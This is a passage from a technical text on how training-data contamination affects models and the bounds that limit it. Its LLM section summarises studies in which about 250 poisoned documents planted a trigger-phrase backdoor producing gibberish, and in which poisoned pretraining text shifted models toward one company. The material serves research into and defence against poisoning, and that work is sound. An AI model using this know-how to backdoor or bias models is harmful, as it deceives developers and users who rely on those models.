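Raising w and ε separately shows which part of a combined bound is loose. In the running example with the Huber loss, a displacement of 0.1 alone changes the slope by 0.067, and the bound is 0.2. Replacing 1% of the data alone changes it by 0.009, and the bound is 0.04. The replacement term is therefore proportionally looser, although the displacement term contributes more to the total.

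### What a measured change can prove

Each contaminated run gives a lower bound on the worst-case harm, because the worst contamination does at least as much harm as the one in the run. A theorem gives an upper bound. The true worst case lies between the two, and the gap between them can be large even when the upper bound is exact. The table shows this for ridge regression on 1,000 records, with every label shifted by 0.1.

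| Direction of the shifts | Change in slope |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random for each record | about 0.002 |
| Up for every record | 0 |
| Up at x = 1, down at x = −1 | 0.067 |
| Upper limit from the theorem | 0.067 |

An analyst who tried only random shifts would conclude that the bound was about thirty times too large. Searching for more harmful contamination raises the lower limit, and for very small models the mixed-integer programs described earlier can make the two limits equal.

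If a measured change is larger than the bound by more than the noise, either an assumption of the theorem is false or the contamination exceeded the stated limits. A measured change below the bound proves much less, since nobody has tried every contamination.

### Variation between runs

Two networks trained on the same clean data with different seeds give different predictions. A test can't detect harm from contamination that is much smaller than this difference. Using the same seed for the clean and contaminated runs helps only if the two models stay similar, and small differences in the data can make them diverge during training.

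Suppose test accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With three clean and three contaminated runs on unrelated seeds, the average difference has a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points. Three matched pairs, each sharing a seed, reduce the margin to 1.1 points if the accuracies within a pair have a correlation of 0.9. If the correlation is 0.5, the margin is 2.5 points, which is no better than with unrelated seeds. Clean runs that share a seed and differ only in a few harmless records can be used to estimate the correlation.

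Searching over many contaminations and picking the worst can exaggerate the harm. If 20 contaminations are all harmless, the worst-looking one will still appear about 1.9 standard deviations worse than average by chance. The analyst should therefore retrain on that contamination with new seeds and report only the new result.

### How harm grows with the contaminated fraction

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) ran such a test on language models. They corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared each model with one trained on clean data with the same architecture, token budget and training schedule. They measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model predicts the next token well, on clean text. The relative rise in perplexity was close to C·ε^a, where a was not a whole number and varied with model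 size and training time.

That is surprising because a smooth loss gives a = 2. Let g be the average gradient on the contaminant minus that on clean data, both at the clean minimiser, and let H be the curvature there. Mixture contamination moves the minimiser by approximately −εH⁻¹g. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a move of order ε raises it only by order ε². In the running example without a penalty, shifting 1% of the labels by 50 moves the slope by 0.5 and raises the clean error by 0.125, while shifting 0.1% moves the slope by 0.05 and raises the error by 0.00125. A bound on clean error proportional to ε therefore becomes proportionally looser as ε shrinks, even if a bound on predictions proportional to ε is exact.

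The quadratic law holds only if the clean model minimises the loss used for evaluation. A ridge penalty, early stopping or contamination already in the baseline breaks this condition and adds a term proportional to ε. For example, if harm is quadratic and the "clean" data already contain 1% of the same contaminant, adding another 0.1% does 21 times as much harm as adding 0.1% to truly clean data.

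Halder and colleagues obtain a fractional exponent, which none of the above produces, from heavy-tailed data and a learner that clips large values. A higher clipping threshold keeps more of the rare clean signal but lets contamination do more damage, and the best threshold depends on ε. They solve a regression model in which the chance of a clean value above t is t^(−q). The harm at the best threshold is of order ε^(q/(q+2)) if the number of records is a fixed multiple of the number of parameters, and of order ε^(2−2/q) if records vastly outnumber parameters.

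For q = 2 these are √ε and ε, so a hundredfold cut in contamination reduces the harm tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. The rates differ because the first case has only a few clean records per parameter, so one bad record can ruin a parameter, and ε determines how many are ruined. In the second case, each parameter has many clean records, which dilute the effect of the bad ones.

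Their simulations match both exponents. Extending the result to language models is more speculative because it relies on their modelling hypothesis that training time acts as a kind of clipping threshold. They also warn that the law may not hold for arbitrarily small ε, so extrapolating from tests at a high contamination rate to a low one may be unreliable. If a stayed below 1 as ε approached zero, no bound of the form K·ε could hold for every ε, because ε^a shrinks more slowly than ε.

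### A near-constant number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported the largest experiment of this kind up to then. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 contaminated documents. With three seeds for each combination, this made 72 models.

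The contamination was a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. The test compared the perplexity of each model's output on 300 prompts with and without the phrase. Comparing a model with itself removes much of the variation between runs. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 meant that the text had clearly degraded.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this gave them no visible protection. In Anthropic's published graphs, the final increase with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, the final increases at all four sizes were between about 355 and 460. The shaded bands in the graphs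 show the range of three runs, and a fourth run would have only an even chance of falling inside it, so the results are enough to establish that the backdoor worked but not to rank the model sizes.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor's success. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. They didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that developers apply before release. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. The failure with 100 documents is a result about one attack, so it doesn't show that 100 documents are safe.

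A constant count is a serious problem for a bound stated in ε. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. If they raise the probability of gibberish after the phrase from 0 to nearly 1, a bound K·ε on that probability is valid only if K is at least about 1/ε.

| Parameters | Training tokens | ε | Smallest valid K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
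| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 330,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 620,000 |

K has to grow in proportion to the size of the dataset, which would happen in the bound for kernel methods if the regularisation strength λ shrank as 1/n. A guarantee that ε stays below a fixed level also becomes weaker as datasets grow. If ε is 0.001%, the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model could contain about 1,500 poisoned documents, six times as many as the backdoor needed.

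A short calculation suggests why the fraction matters so little here. Suppose the phrase occurs in a fraction p of clean documents and in every contaminated one. Among the documents that contain it, the contaminated share is

ε/(ε + (1−ε)p).

If the phrase never occurs in clean text, p is zero and the share is 100% for every positive ε. A model that learned the observed distribution perfectly would produce gibberish after the phrase however small ε was, so no useful bound proportional to ε can hold for such a model at that prompt. The number of documents then matters only because the model needs enough examples to learn the association.

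A bound on average clean loss can still be small, because prompts with the trigger phrase barely affect the average. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) defines data quality as one minus the corrupted fraction, to predict a model's overall loss. By this measure, the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model had a quality of 99.99984%, even though the model had a backdoor.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) varied the fraction of contaminated tokens instead of the count, as earlier work had done. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters with 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of tokens contaminated, and measured how much the models came to favour one company over a competitor. Before instruction tuning, the effect at a given fraction was roughly the same for every model size, especially at the higher fractions,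 although the largest model had seen 20 times as many contaminated tokens as the smallest. After instruction tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%.

The second experiment isn't a replication of the first, and the two results may be compatible. Clean text often mentions well-known companies, so p is well above zero and the contaminated share depends on ε. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly, but if it is right, a constant number of contaminated examples is enough for behaviours that clean data never address, while the contaminated fraction is the better measure for opinions on common subjects.

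### Image generators

Contamination doesn't always make a model worse, as an earlier result on *diffusion models* shows. These models generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained more than 50 of them on images with labels or captions. In the main experiments, they gave up to 20% of the images a random label or another image's caption.

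Corruption of up to 7.5% improved most measures of quality and diversity, and higher levels made almost all of them worse. One measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the squared W_2 distance between normal distributions fitted to features of real and generated images. Chen and colleagues argue that slight corruption stops a model from reproducing its training data too closely. They prove a version of this for data from a mixture of normal distributions, with normally distributed noise added to the numerical representation of the labels. The theorem supports the explanation but doesn't predict the 7.5% figure.

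Someone checking a bound should record the direction of a change as well as its size. A bound on the size of the change holds whether the model gets better or worse, but an analyst who tested only 5% corruption might wrongly conclude that 20% is harmless.

A single round of training can also miss contamination that builds up when models train on the output of earlier models. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study a process that adds new real data and new synthetic data in every round and keeps everything from earlier rounds. Let α be the real share of each addition, and suppose that training on n clean records gives an error of order n^(−p). After t rounds the error is of order

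t^(−min(p, α)),

with an extra logarithm if p = α. For p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many when α is above 0.5. If the real data always come from the same biased distribution, the models converge to that distribution, so more rounds can't remove a constant displacement.

The theorem requires a convex distance, meaning that mixing in a fraction ε of a distribution at distance D adds at most εD. W_p is not convex for p above 1, although Wang and colleagues list every W_p as convex. In the second running example, 1% of the labels move by 50, so convexity would limit W_2 to 0.5, but its actual value is 5. The theorem does apply to W_1 and total variation. Wang and colleagues report that experiments on simulated data, images and text agree with their theory.

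Changing the training objective can reduce the damage from contamination. In *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising*, Li and Dong (2026) give less weight to records that the model fits badly, much as β-divergences do in regression. One version gives a record with scaled squared error m the weight e^(−m/4), which is 0.78 at m = 1 and 0.007 at m = 20. With 30% of the CIFAR-10 training data contaminated, their best version lowered the FID from 93.0 to 77.5. Li and Dong present the theory as a way to design the objective, and say that it doesn't guarantee convergence. The experiment therefore shows an improvement on particular contaminated data but doesn't establish how the method performs in the worst case.

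In *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026) prove a worst-case result, but for shift at deployment. The model learns from clean data, and the distribution it must reproduce then shifts by up to ρ in W_2. The error in the learned denoising direction has one term from the finite sample and another of order ρ²/(t₀(T − t₀)), where t₀ and T are the shortest and longest diffusion times considered. No method can improve on the order of the second term.

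Because W_2 is symmetric, the upper bound also applies when a model is trained on the observed distribution and used on the clean one, provided the training records are independent draws from the observed distribution. The bound limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean and learned distributions after the remaining noise is added to both. A displacement of 0.1 raises this limit by about 1 at t₀ = 0.01, where little noise remains, and by about 0.1 at t₀ = 0.1.

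### Signs that a guarantee is empty

Some guarantees fail before anyone trains a model. Four signs are worth checking first.

- The bound is at least as large as the range of possible outputs, like the total variation bound of 4 in the Huber-loss example. For a classifier, the comparison should also include a trivial rule that always gives the same answer.

- The analyst chose the radius after seeing the bound. Working backwards to the largest tolerable w gives only a condition, and the guarantee becomes empty when the analyst presents that w as a fact about the data. A radius with its own source stays the same if the stability constant turns out to be twice as large.

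- The norm has little to do with the harm, as with per-pixel limits and the digits pasted onto photographs. In the language-model experiments, the fraction of contaminated tokens was tiny while the response to one phrase changed completely. It helps to write down the most harmful plausible fault and calculate its size in the chosen distance.

- The reference sample has the same fault as the training data. Suppose a miscalibrated instrument shifted the labels in both samples of the running example by 0.1, up at x = 1 and down at x = −1. The measured W_∞ distance between the samples is zero, yet the slope is wrong by 0.067. If the reference may itself be displaced by up to v, the analyst has to add v to the measured distance. A contaminated reference also spoils the retraining test, because the "clean" model then carries the same error as the one it is supposed to expose.
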